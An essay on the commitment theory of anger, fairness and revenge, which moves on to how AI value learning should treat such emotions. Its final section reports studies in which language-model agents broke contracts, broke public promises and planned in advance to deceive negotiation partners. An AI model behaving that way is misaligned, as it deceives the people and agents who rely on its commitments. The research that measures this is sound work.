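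The same reasoning applies to the seller. Suppose the buyer offers $15,000 if he foresees that she would refuse less, and otherwise offers $11,000. If he foresees it with probability *p*, a policy of refusing $11,000 earns her an average of $5,000*p* more than no sale, while a policy of accepting it earns her $1,000 more. Refusing is better if *p* is above 20 percent. If he is equally likely to make the opposite mistake, and offer $15,000 to a seller who would have accepted $11,000, refusing is better only if he is right more than about 56 percent of the time. If buyers are right nine times in ten, she should refuse $11,000 in both cases.

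Besides being accurate, the buyer's prediction must depend on how the seller would decide. He might be right nine times in ten just because most sellers in her trade refuse low offers. He would then offer her $15,000 whatever her policy was, so refusing would gain her nothing. Her policy wouldn't help either if he judged sellers by how angry they looked. A calm seller needs a buyer who can work out what she would decide, and strangers can seldom do that. Anger makes the prediction easier, because the buyer only has to see that she is furious and know what furious people do.

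The theory also leaves open what happens when both sides choose policies. A buyer could reason the same way and decide never to pay more than $14,000, and then there would be no deal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred version a person chooses a whole policy, with a response to everything she might observe, and that this matters only in some problems with several agents. Haggling may well be one of those problems.

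Defenders of causal decision theory reply that these examples reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will do, whatever their reasons, and that anyone could choose the rewarded action. They admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different result, and no formal test for whether a problem is fair.

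### Where the answers differ on the $11,000

Varying the details of the sale makes the answers easier to tell apart. The buyer may have heard the seller's warning but misjudged her, or he may know nothing about her and offer everyone $11,000. The seller may also have given the warning calmly and feel no anger now.

| | He misjudged her, and she is angry | He knows nothing about her, and she is angry | He misjudged her, and she is calm |
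|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's original view | Walk out | Walk out, if the disposition pays overall | Walk out |
| Parfit | Take the $1,000 | Take it | Take it |
| Binmore | Take it, if she is free to choose | Take it, if she is free to choose | Take it |
| Changed preferences | Walk out, if she is angry enough | Walk out, if she is angry enough | Take it |
| Functional decision theory | Walk out, if buyers predict her well enough | Take it | Walk out, if buyers predict her well enough |

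Parfit's answer is the most convincing for a seller who cares only about money. Walking out can't change what this buyer has already offered, and the sales that made her temper worthwhile are over. If she minds the buyer's gain enough, she has a reason to leave, but that reason comes from what she wants now, not from her earlier threat.

The commitment theory of anger doesn't depend on whether it is rational to act on anger once deterrence has failed. Buyers will raise their offers if they expect her to refuse, whether or not refusing would be rational. Parfit's view even fits the theory, since an emotion is most useful as a commitment device when it makes people do things they wouldn't choose by calculation.

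But a seller who agreed with Parfit might find it easier to talk herself into taking the $1,000, and buyers who knew this would offer her less. Yudkowsky and Soares think it absurd that people should have to hide books on the correct theory of rationality from their loved ones, in case reading the books makes their loved ones do worse. Parfit could accept that hiding the books might sometimes be wise.

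## From the function of an emotion to what a person values

Whether the seller should walk out turned out to depend on how much she minds the buyer's gain. If the commitment theory is right, she minds it because people who resented bad offers used to receive better ones. It's tempting to conclude that her resentment has a rational basis after all, and that the same is true of valuing fairness or wanting wrongdoers to be punished. That conclusion runs together three claims:

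1. The emotion has a strategic explanation. It spread because of how it made other people behave.
2. The emotion still serves the person who has it.
3. What the emotion makes a person want is worth wanting.

### What each claim needs

The first claim is about the past. It needs evidence that people with the disposition did better because others noticed it and treated them differently. That evidence is reasonable for anger but much weaker for depression.

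The second claim also needs facts about the present. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) distinguished adaptations, which natural selection shaped to solve some problem, from behaviour that happens to be adaptive today. He argued that researchers can't test hypotheses about what a mental mechanism is designed to do by only measuring whether people's present behaviour helps them reproduce. If hot-tempered men now had fewer children because so many of them were in prison, their tempers might still have evolved as threats, but that wouldn't make their tempers any less harmful to them today.

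"Serving" a person can also mean several things. A man's temper may get him better prices but lose him his friends, so anyone who makes the second claim has to say which kind of benefit counts.

The third claim requires a judgement about value, which cannot be derived from facts about payoffs. Suppose a landlord enjoys frightening his tenants, who pay on time as a result. His enjoyment may have evolved because it brought his ancestors similar advantages. Neither fact is a reason to think that tenants' fear is good in itself. The third claim can also be true when the second is false, since staying with a friend through a long illness may be worth doing even if it brings a person only expense.

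Philosophers disagree about whether the third claim is ever true of anger. According to *What to do about anger?*, some regard anger as an apt reaction to injustice, and others think it ruins moral and political life. The first group thinks anger detects the destruction of something valuable. If they're right, an angry person may want something worth wanting, but it's worth wanting because of the injustice, not because of any advantage anger gave her ancestors.

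The third claim hardly applies to depression. Anger gives people a new goal, whereas depression mostly takes away the goals they had.

### Wanting revenge without wanting its benefits

Natural selection can only leave people with dispositions that used to work, and can't adjust their behaviour to suit their present situation. An evolved function is therefore not a goal that people secretly pursue. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's remark that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". If taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

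In the same way, an angry man wants the person who wronged him to suffer. He may not care about having a reputation for toughness, even if anger evolved because it earned his ancestors one.

The difference is clearest when revenge can no longer do any good. Suppose a builder took $20,000 from a retired teacher and disappeared. Years later she learns that he is dying in a hospital abroad. For $50 she could have him moved from his quiet room to a noisy ward for his last week. He would think it was a booking error, nobody else would know, and he will never cheat anyone again. Spending the $50 would not get her money back, earn her a reputation for retaliating, or protect other customers, but if she wants him to suffer, she has as much reason to do it as ever. She may well decide against it, but any temptation she feels is hard to explain as a wish to deter someone.

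In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) tested a similar situation, in which people could pay to punish someone who would never learn of the punishment. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid. Crockett and colleagues concluded that people have a desire for retribution that doesn't depend on deterring anyone. Private rejections of unfair offers also suggest such a desire, although they cost only the person who refuses.

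*Does suffering suffice?* is more cautious about this evidence. It reports that many people, though not a majority, punished in secret, and that people punished significantly more often when the offender would find out, which means many people also want the offender to get the message. It also suggests that secret punishment could instead come from habit, because people who are used to protecting their reputation go on doing so when nobody is watching.

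That explanation is hard to rule out, because a habit of punishing and a desire to see the offender suffer would both lead people to pay. Giving people practice at acting in secret might distinguish the two, since those who punish out of habit should stop once they get used to the secrecy, while those who want the offender to suffer should continue. On either explanation, though, the people who paid weren't calculating the benefits of a tough reputation, since they knew they would get none.

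### Where people learn what to be angry about

Frank's theory explains why getting angry when wronged might benefit a person, but not what that person will count as a wrong. In *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, Sripada and Stich (2004) argue that many emotions depend on a person's "value structure", their term for the goals, values and norms the person has in mind. They cite the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who thought the trigger for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine". That trigger may be the same everywhere, but nobody can recognise a demeaning offence without knowing the local norms.

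Sripada and Stich say these values come from genes, individual experience and, probably most of all, other people. Any of these sources can supply values that harm the person who holds them, and the emotions that follow will be harmful too. They call such emotions irrational, mainly meaning that the emotions reduce a person's reproductive success in the environment where he actually lives. An emotion can be irrational in this sense and still serve everything the person cares about.

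Values can become harmful when they stay the same while circumstances change. For example, the fear of closed spaces that once kept people out of deep caves now stops some people from using lifts. Sripada and Stich's main cultural example is the culture of honour, in which men answer insults with violence to protect their reputations. Such cultures have appeared in many places where herds are easy to steal and the state doesn't reliably punish thieves.

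In two experiments by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, a large man bumped into white male students at the University of Michigan and insulted them. Observers rated most of the students from the American South as more angry than amused, and most of the northerners as more amused than angry. Cortisol and testosterone, hormones associated with stress and aggression, also rose much more in the southerners. Yet their families had worked for generations in business, the professions and the civil service, in places with reliable police.

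These experiments measured the students' anger but not whether it harmed them. Later research that Sripada and Stich cite suggests that southerners no longer think less of a man who ignores an insult, but mistakenly believe that other people do. If so, a man may fight to keep the respect of people who would have respected him anyway.

Values can also be harmful from the start. People can seldom test whether a norm works, so they copy successful people and follow the majority. Copying is a good policy overall, but people pick up harmful habits along with useful ones. Sripada and Stich mention mothers in poor countries who took up formula feeding partly because advertisements associated it with high status. They also describe the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who refuse to eat snake even when they know it isn't poisonous. Closely related groups nearby have no such rule. Anger could spread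 the same way. A boy who admires a rich, touchy uncle might copy his touchiness as well as his business methods.

Sripada and Stich say they don't disagree with Frank but consider his account incomplete. A general readiness to get angry could have evolved just as he describes, but whether a particular man's anger benefits him depends on what sets it off. Getting angry about stolen sheep protects his sheep, while getting angry about a joke commits him to a fight over something that nobody was trying to take. Their examples show that this can happen but not how often, and they acknowledge that effects on reproductive success are hard to test.

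### Strangers, courts and contracts

The same temper can save a person money in one setting and cost him money in another. Suppose thieves take ten sheep a year, worth $200 each, from a calm herder. His hot-tempered neighbour loses only two, but has one fight a year that costs him $900 in injuries and lost work. The calm herder loses $2,000 a year and the neighbour $1,300, so his temper saves him $700 a year. Then the police arrive and prevent nine thefts in ten. The calm herder now loses $200 a year. The neighbour loses $40 worth of sheep, but if he still has his annual fight, he loses $940 in all. His temper now costs him $740 a year, before any fine.

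Living among strangers has a similar effect. If a woman's refusals win her better offers in a village because people gossip about them, the same refusals may only lose her money in a city where nobody has heard of her.

Written contracts can replace the emotions behind promises. The aunt with the orchard could sign an agreement to pay her nephew a $3,000 bonus, and he would pick her fruit whether or not she was capable of gratitude. Courts also punish people on behalf of victims who would lose too much by doing it themselves.

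But no court will enforce a promise to get up for the baby, or to stay friends with someone who goes bankrupt. Family and friends still deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's tempers. So anger and guilt may be as useful among them as they ever were, and much less useful in a dispute with a bank. We would need evidence beyond these sums to know how often anger and guilt are useful overall.

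### Whether a strategic origin discredits the wish to punish

Many people want wrongdoers to suffer and also judge that wrongdoers deserve it. If natural selection would have led people to this judgement whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems obvious is poor evidence for it. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

Street (2006) made the best-known argument of this kind, about values in general, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. One of her examples is the judgement that if someone has deliberately harmed you, you have a reason to avoid him or seek his punishment. People could have thought it a reason to seek his company and reward him, but anyone inclined that way would probably have left fewer descendants. Street thinks selection acted on such basic inclinations, not directly on considered judgements. People can reflect on an inclination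 and reject it, but if their inclinations had been very different, their judgements would have been too.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good, bad or deserved whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist has to say how these truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped people's values. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be right. Street argues that reflection can't correct these values, because people can test a value only against their other values, which the same pressures shaped.

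The realist's alternative is that evolution favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Street thinks a better and simpler explanation is that people who avoided or retaliated against those who harmed them benefited from doing so, whether or not anyone deserved it. This explanation needs no independent truths about value and makes clear where the benefit came from. It also accounts for inclinations that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

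Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolution tracked moral truth by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Darwin and moral realism* argues that, whether a particular claim about value is true or false, a realist can accept one of Street's two options. For example, if living is good, creatures that evolved to value their lives would be right about this without having detected anything.

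Other critics argue that Street's reasoning would rule out too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that it would also rule out objective reasons for belief, which is much harder to accept. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, says the philosopher Katia Vavova makes the related objection that debunking leads to scepticism about everything.

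Street concludes that values depend on people's attitudes, not that nobody deserves punishment. On that view, a value isn't suspect just because it evolved. On one such theory, a person's reasons depend on which judgements would survive reflection, so a wish to punish that survived reflection would be as well founded as any other value.

Her argument also applies equally to caring for one's children and punishing wrongdoers. Someone who uses it to dismiss retribution but not parental care needs a further reason to treat them differently.

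The strategic explanation supports punishing a swindler when punishment stops him or others from swindling people. But people who believe in desert think the dying builder should suffer even though nothing good would come of it. The commitment theory predicts that people will feel strongly about such cases anyway, because anger that stopped whenever it was no longer useful wouldn't commit anyone to retaliating. The strength of the teacher's feeling is therefore poor evidence that the builder deserves the noisy ward.

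He might still deserve it. She might have other grounds for thinking so, and those would need to be assessed separately. So a strategic origin weakens the argument that retribution is right because it feels obviously right, but it doesn't settle whether he deserves it. Even this limited conclusion depends on anger having evolved in roughly the way the theory says, and Street describes her own evolutionary premises as speculative.

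### Whether to check an emotion or look for a need

People have to decide what to do with an emotion even though philosophers haven't agreed about realism. They can ask whether what the emotion suggests is true, or they can treat it as a sign of a need and try to meet that need.

johnswentworth (2025), in *Generalized Hangriness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, combines the two. Its model is being "hangry", or angry because of hunger. A hungry man thinks his family is being inconsiderate, then eats and finds that they weren't so bad. His anger was mostly wrong about his family, but it came from a real need for food. *Generalized Hangriness* recommends treating other emotions the same way, by setting aside what they suggest and asking what else they reveal. A programmer who is furious after three hours with a badly documented piece of software may mainly be tired.

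*Refining Generalized Hangriness* replies that emotions are signals that redirect a person's energy, not claims, and that habits of language and culture turn them into claims so quickly that people don't notice. On this view, a person who keeps getting angry for bad reasons should examine those habits, which fits Sripada and Stich's account of where the triggers of anger come from. One reader of johnswentworth's post said that hungry people usually complain about real annoyances but exaggerate them. Someone who tends to suppress anger could learn from those complaints.

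If anger is a commitment, checking whether it is justified is safer than checking whether acting on it is worthwhile. The aunt with the orchard makes a more effective threat if she checks what her nephew did before losing her temper, but she no longer has a threat if she also asks whether revenge is worth the money.

Looking for a need carries a different risk, because we may confuse what a person wants with what their emotion evolved to secure. The angry man is hungry now, and he can confirm it by eating. But a friend who tells the retired teacher that she really needs protection from swindlers may be making that mistake. She may agree, hire a good lawyer and forget the builder. If she feels safe and still wants him to suffer, though, protection wasn't what she wanted.

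The approach suits depression better. A depressed mother may not want anything in particular, so there is little to check, but she may badly need sleep.

### Which values the account could explain

A commitment helps the person who has it by changing what other people do. So one way to test whether the theory could explain a value is to ask whether the value would have helped its holder if nobody else could have known about it.

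Retribution passes this test most clearly, because a hidden desire for revenge deters nobody. The theory also explains some of the value people place on fairness. It explains a poor man's refusal to take less than his share better than a rich man's feeling that he has too much. It can explain why people insist on some standard of fairness, but which standard probably depends more on where they grew up. The theory has more trouble explaining why observers in Crockett and colleagues' experiment paid to punish people who had wronged someone else. Perhaps people known for defending strangers gained allies, but that is a further hypothesis.

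Loyalty fits Frank's account of honesty. A loyal friend stays when someone richer or more amusing comes along, so it's safe to lend him money or tell him a secret. A friend who reconsidered the friendship every month would be worth much less, even if he had always decided to stay. Like revenge, loyalty can outlast its usefulness, as when a man keeps a promise to someone who has died.

The theory doesn't explain why people value beauty, curiosity or play. A man who stops on a mountain path to look at the evening light isn't threatening or promising anything. A child who turns over a stone to see what lives underneath learns something even if nobody is watching. A girl who plays alone, building a tower of blocks and knocking it down, doesn't get better terms from anyone by enjoying it. These tastes may have evolutionary explanations of their own, and people sometimes use them to impress others,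 but they are worth having even without an audience.

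## Using the account to specify human values for an AI system

A person can be furious about an unfair offer without working out whether she cares about fairness, revenge or the money. The designer of an AI system that acts for her has to decide which of these she cares about, because the system's behavior will depend on the answer.

Few designers expect to list human values by hand. In value learning, an AI system instead infers them from what people do and say. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for such systems. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them by observing people's choices.

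### Three readings of a rejected offer

Suppose a photographer and a picture agency have sold a photograph for $1,000, and the buyer will pay once they agree how to divide the money. The agency makes a final offer of $300. The photographer refuses and the sale falls through, so she loses $300 and the agency loses $700. An AI system that handles her accounts could record this in three ways:

- She made a mistake. She wants money, but she lost her temper.
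- She has a taste for punishment. Each dollar the agency loses is worth at least 43 cents to her, since she gave up $300 to cost it $700.
- She was following a bargaining policy. Agencies that expect her to refuse low offers make better ones.

Now suppose a payment service starts splitting the money from all her future sales equally, so she no longer has to refuse anything to get fair terms. One old sale falls outside the service, and the agency again offers her $300 of $1,000. Nobody else will hear her answer. The system also finds that it could spend $50 to secretly cost the agency $500.

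| What the system recorded | Another $300 offer before the service starts | The last $300 offer, in private | Spending $50 to cost the agency $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Accepts | Accepts | Doesn't |
| A taste for punishment | Refuses | Refuses | Does |
| A bargaining policy | Refuses | Accepts | Doesn't |

If an AI system recorded her anger as a mistake, it would accept low offers for her, and agencies that noticed would make more of them. A system that recorded her anger as a desire to punish would keep hurting the agency even after the agency could no longer treat her badly.

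A wrong reading matters more when the system is more capable than she is. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system models a person's values by observing their behaviour. They point out that such a system can pursue the person's goals with abilities the person lacks, whereas a system that only imitates people can't learn to do better than they do.

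More observations of the same kind won't settle which reading is right. Suppose the system starts by giving the three readings equal chances. It assumes that someone who only wanted money would refuse by mistake one time in five, and that someone with either of the other motives would refuse nine times in ten. After one refusal, it gives a mistake a 10 percent chance and the other two readings 45 percent each. Further refusals would soon make a mistake very unlikely, but the other two readings would stay equally likely.

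The AI system would learn more from a refusal in private. If someone following a policy would refuse in private only one time in ten, the chance that the photographer has a taste for punishment rises to about 86 percent. But this shows only that she wasn't calculating, because anger that evolved to win better offers could make her refuse in private too. It also doesn't show whether she would miss her anger if she no longer needed it.

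### Serving the interest that anger protected

The designer could treat her anger as a means of protecting an interest and have the system serve that interest. Once the payment service guaranteed her half, the system would let the refusals lapse.

The best argument for this comes from negotiation. Sarma and Hay describe two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food because they want something spicy, and the other asks for Italian because they want noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Indian and Italian were their positions, and the friends could agree once they looked at the values behind them. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between people, and even between cultures, may be conflicts of position that a more intelligent system could resolve.

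They also expect some behaviour to become unnecessary. A family that escapes from a war zone may no longer need the habits that kept it alive there. Similarly, if an AI system solved major problems in food or energy production, people might no longer need some of their other long-standing habits. The photographer's refusals could be among these habits.

But the designer has to know which interest the anger protected. On the commitment account, it protected her interest in getting better offers, and the payment service provides those. On the recalibrational theory, anger gets other people to give more weight to the angry person's welfare. An agency that pays her half because a computer forces it to may give her welfare no more weight than before.

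A functional explanation of the photographer's anger can go further than better offers. Better offers presumably helped her ancestors by bringing in more food, which kept more of their children alive. A designer who stops at fair payment does so because the photographer cares about being paid fairly and doesn't care about maximising her descendants. The designer can use the theory to suggest what her anger might be for, but still has to find out which of those things she wants.

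Sarma and Hay's own proposal treats rage as more than a position. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Rage drives an animal towards a threat and usually feels bad, but it can also bring a feeling of triumph, which an AI system would remove if it removed every threat.

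The list is meant as a starting point for a learner, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. This is a sensible use, because knowing that all mammals can feel rage should make the system slower to dismiss the photographer's refusal as an error. But it doesn't explain why $300 insults her and $450 might not.

### Keeping what the angry person wants

The designer could have the system treat what a person wants when she is angry as something she values in its own right, provided she endorses it when she thinks it over. The system is supposed to serve her, and her anger is still hers even though it was once useful to her ancestors.

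In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) gives a theory of how something that began as a means could become an end. Animals can't observe their own reproductive success, so evolution gave them rewards for things that tended to increase it. Sotala suggests that people form concepts of situations in which they were rewarded, and that these concepts acquire a positive or negative feeling of their own. Sotala defines human values as concepts that carry such feelings.

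A simulation by Singh and colleagues in 2009 shows how this could work for play. Their artificial agents couldn't do anything to increase their fitness during the first half of their lives, but the agents that did best found it rewarding to learn simple behaviours in this "childhood" that they needed later. Such an agent learns the behaviours because it finds them rewarding, without any information about their later use.

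Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive when the original source of reward disappears, from instrumental values, which do not. This suggests a test for the photographer. If low offers stop bothering her after a year of guaranteed equal shares, her refusals were instrumental. If they still make her angry, she values something besides the money.

He also explains why a system shouldn't infer her values from her choices alone. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. A system that recorded only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The photographer's refusal could be the same sort of failure, and how she feels about it afterwards is useful evidence.

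Feelings can also mislead. Sotala distinguishes wanting something from liking it and focuses on liking because he thinks it is closer to what matters to people. On this view, someone who craves revenge but gets no satisfaction from it hardly values it. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and the system would need that explanation for someone who loses her temper and regrets it.

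The system might also be able to change what she values. It could predict that she would stop minding low offers if it gradually got her used to them, and then treat her new calm as proof that it had served her well. Sotala's safeguard is that the system mustn't do this unless she would approve of it, judging by her present values.

### What she would want if she knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed ignoring where values came from and asking what people would want if they were better informed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives an example in which Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help him should give him box B.

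Under the full proposal, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, a very advanced AI system would do what all existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of these improved people would predictably want the same things. Yudkowsky meant the proposal for designers who are extremely confident that they can give a system complicated goals. According to a note in his original paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the paper went out of date within two days, though he thought the text was still close to right.

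This approach handles simple factual mistakes well. If the photographer refused because she thought the picture had sold for $5,000, she would have wanted to accept had she known the real price.

The implications for anger are less clear. An emotion is a commitment only if the person can't switch it off, and the extrapolated photographer has better self-control than the real one. She might calm down and take the $300. If the system always did what she would do, agencies could offer $300 every time without risking a refusal. But she would also understand bargaining better, so she might want the system to refuse on her behalf. The answer depends on whether the system should act on what she would want in this one sale or on how she would want it to behave in all of them.

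More knowledge might also remove some of the wish to hurt people. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* discusses a ruler who, its author thinks, has done terrible things. The post questions the common belief that he would keep doing them even if he had everything he wanted, were under no pressure to keep control and could make himself wiser. If that doubt is justified, some cruelty is a response to insecurity and would stop once the person felt secure. But the retired teacher in the earlier example felt safe and might still have wanted the dying builder to suffer. People who disagree about whether the builder deserves to suffer might still disagree after hearing every argument, and then the proposal would give the system no instruction about him.

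### Defining values by evolution

In late 2025, Roger Dearnaley objected that nobody knows whether this extrapolation would reach an answer, or whether it would reach only one. His post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes starting instead from a definition of human values as any evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. Under this definition, human values include liking flowers, honesty and mild weather. They also include both the wish to have all the money in the local bank and the evolved compromises that stop people from taking it.

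The definition covers adaptations themselves, not the functions they evolved to serve. A liking for sugar is an adaptation, so it counts as a human value even though it now makes people ill. The photographer's resentment would likewise count even if it no longer got her anything.

Dearnaley doesn't claim that evolution supplies a complete ranking of outcomes. He thinks people's shared moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open. They are clearly against killing everyone and in favour of fairness. They probably rank an equal split above a $300 offer, then, but they may not rank a $300 offer against no sale at all. Both of these complete rankings would fit:

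- equal split, then $300, then no sale
- equal split, then no sale, then $300

The system has to choose between the last two outcomes when it answers the agency, so the definition may not help with the decision that raised the question.

It handles changing circumstances better. Dearnaley expects AI systems to ask what to do about values that no longer suit the environment, such as the love of sugar and fat. They could respect these values, replace them with the ones people would have if they had evolved for modern life, find some compromise, or develop better drugs so that the old values do less harm. He notes that societies usually let people do as they like when little is at stake, and use warnings and social pressure when the danger is greater. For serious cases with no easy fix, he would have the systems discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, without pushing the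 extrapolation to its limit. Under that approach, the photographer could go on refusing $300 offers, but a man about to kill someone over an insult would meet more resistance.

One reader of the post objected that human values conflict with each other every day, so they can't be equated with what is good. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values that the great majority of people share. He added that these could include conditional values, such as giving more weight to social cohesion if one's society was in danger during one's youth. Anger might involve a conditional value as well. If people are built to become touchy when they grow up where nobody punishes thieves, their touchiness would count as a human value.

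The same critic said that copying human values into an AI system wouldn't make it safe, because people also value ambition and dominance. Dearnaley agreed that an AI system shouldn't have a human wish to preserve itself. A system can model the photographer's resentment of low offers without having any resentment of its own.

The critic's strongest objection was that evolved values favour one's own group, and that caring about everyone developed late and is unusual. Dearnaley answered that in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should count the whole species as their tribe. The critic pointed out that technologically advanced groups are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's answer may be good advice, but it relies on people reflecting on their instincts and correcting them. This supports another reader's view that the proposal continued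 Yudkowsky's rather than replacing it. Dearnaley conceded that calling it an alternative was an oversimplification, but he still considers evolutionary psychology a firmer definition to start from.

He admits that the field isn't ready, because much of it consists of plausible but untested stories, and value learning would require researchers and AI systems to more or less solve it for humans. The dispute over why people reject unfair offers in private shows how far off a solution is, even for behaviour that experimenters can study in an afternoon.

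### Whether an AI system would arrive at the same values

If anger and a sense of fairness solve a bargaining problem, an AI system that has to bargain might develop them without being taught. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this kind of hope in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a companion piece to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their main example is kindness. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict each other's behaviour and used their own brains as models. Imagining someone else's pain made them wince, and empathy grew partly out of this side effect. An AI system doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way, so it has to build its model of people from scratch, and it could learn to predict pain without being bothered by it.

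Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm. Someone who had seen only living arms might expect any arm to need soft skin and blood. Those features solve problems of living tissue, and a metal arm with an electric motor can lift things without them. They say that people do many things by rule of thumb that another mind could do by explicit reasoning. The photographer gets better offers because she resents bad ones. A machine could get better offers by working out which offers to refuse, without resenting any of them.

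Human values also depend on accidents of culture. They think Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end slavery, and they doubt that every course of history would have led people to value everyone equally. Sripada and Stich's evidence on honour suggests that culture also shapes anger, since people respond differently to the same insult depending on where they grew up.

The argument's account of the past is speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the real story is more complex. But the argument depends only on the claim that one problem can have several solutions, and the example of the calculating seller who refuses low offers as a policy already showed this for bargaining. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up human reactions to unfairness, as the next section discusses. Even so, the strategic value of fairness doesn't guarantee that a system will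 care about it for anyone else's sake.

### Which mistake is worse

If the designer teaches the system to respect the photographer's anger, and the system later reads that such anger evolved as a threat, it may stop respecting it. It would be following Street's argument, concluding from the anger's evolutionary origin that the anger is not evidence of what is fair.

Dale and Saad think debunking arguments of this kind could affect any choice of values for an AI system, including a procedure for combining many people's preferences. Such a procedure has to be fair, but evolution may have favoured certain ideas of fairness because they helped people cooperate and survive. If so, that may be a reason not to use those ideas to choose the procedure. Learning values from behaviour would not protect a system that encountered these arguments later.

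They recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They imagine a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, then stops caring about friends and family because those attachments have tribal origins too. Similarly, a system that discarded revenge because revenge has a strategic origin could discard loyalty for the same reason.

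To reduce the risk, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. In their suggested test, three copies of a language model receive invented evidence that people evolved to think early death is bad. The models then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact hypothetical, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes if at least one votes no. Dale and Saad present the proposal as a sketch and accept that it suits only situations in which waiting is safer than acting. It doesn't suit a final offer, because failing to agree in time amounts to refusing.

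The opposite mistake is to preserve a bargaining posture after it has stopped serving its purpose. Sotala warns of "value lock-in", in which an AI system learns one set of values and keeps enforcing it after people have changed. If the photographer's system and the agency's system have each learned to insist on 60 percent, no sale outside the payment service will ever go through. Two people might tire of the dispute or make friends, but the systems would keep making the same demands. If the dispute were a family feud, people could die because the systems maintained a deterrent that the police had made unnecessary.

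In the photographer's case, discarding the value is the harder mistake to notice. If the system wrongly refuses one $300 offer a month, she loses $3,600 a year, and she can see that in her accounts and tell it to stop. If it wrongly accepts them, her income goes up, and her accounts don't record that she would have been ashamed to take the money. This is a good reason for the system to keep refusing these offers until she says otherwise, but a much weaker reason to keep refusing in a feud, where a wrong refusal to settle may be impossible to undo.

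The system could also explain to her that she'll get half of every future sale whatever she does, and ask whether she still wants to turn the agency down. The theory of commitment suggests what to ask about, which helps because she may never have considered that her anger had a use. But she may answer differently an hour after the insult than a month later, and the designer would still have to decide which answer to follow.

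## Giving AI systems the power to commit, with or without emotions

The photographer's AI system could refuse every $300 offer without being angry. A single rule, such as refusing anything below half, could make it as stubborn as an angry person. But the rule would win her better offers only if the agency knew about it and was sure that she wouldn't delete it when a final offer arrived. An artificial agent can therefore commit itself without anger, but only in a way that others can check.

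### Contracts and published policies

One substitute for emotions is a contract enforced by an outside authority. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that the authority can enforce an agreement only if it knows what the parties agreed, which a contract records. In the paper's tests, agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did poorly when the two sides' positions were unequal.

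Without enforcement, a contract may do little to constrain a language model. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several simulated weeks. Models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of runs, and continued to do so when the terms became easier to meet. Instructions not to cheat, or institutional incentives, cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though the models then earned noticeably less. An instruction can thus help a model keep its commitments, as guilt does for Frank's honest people, but a partner who can't see the instruction has no reason to rely on it.

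Bare promises did no better. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played one-round games, such as deciding how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenters assigned each model a public promise, then let it choose privately, with no penalty for breaking the promise. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases, though they may not have treated the assigned promises as their own.

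In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models went through ten rounds of planning privately, announcing an intention and then acting. Where deception was most common, the models had already planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks at a different failure, in which an agent promises something its setup doesn't allow. For example, an assistant with no memory between conversations might promise to check back next week.

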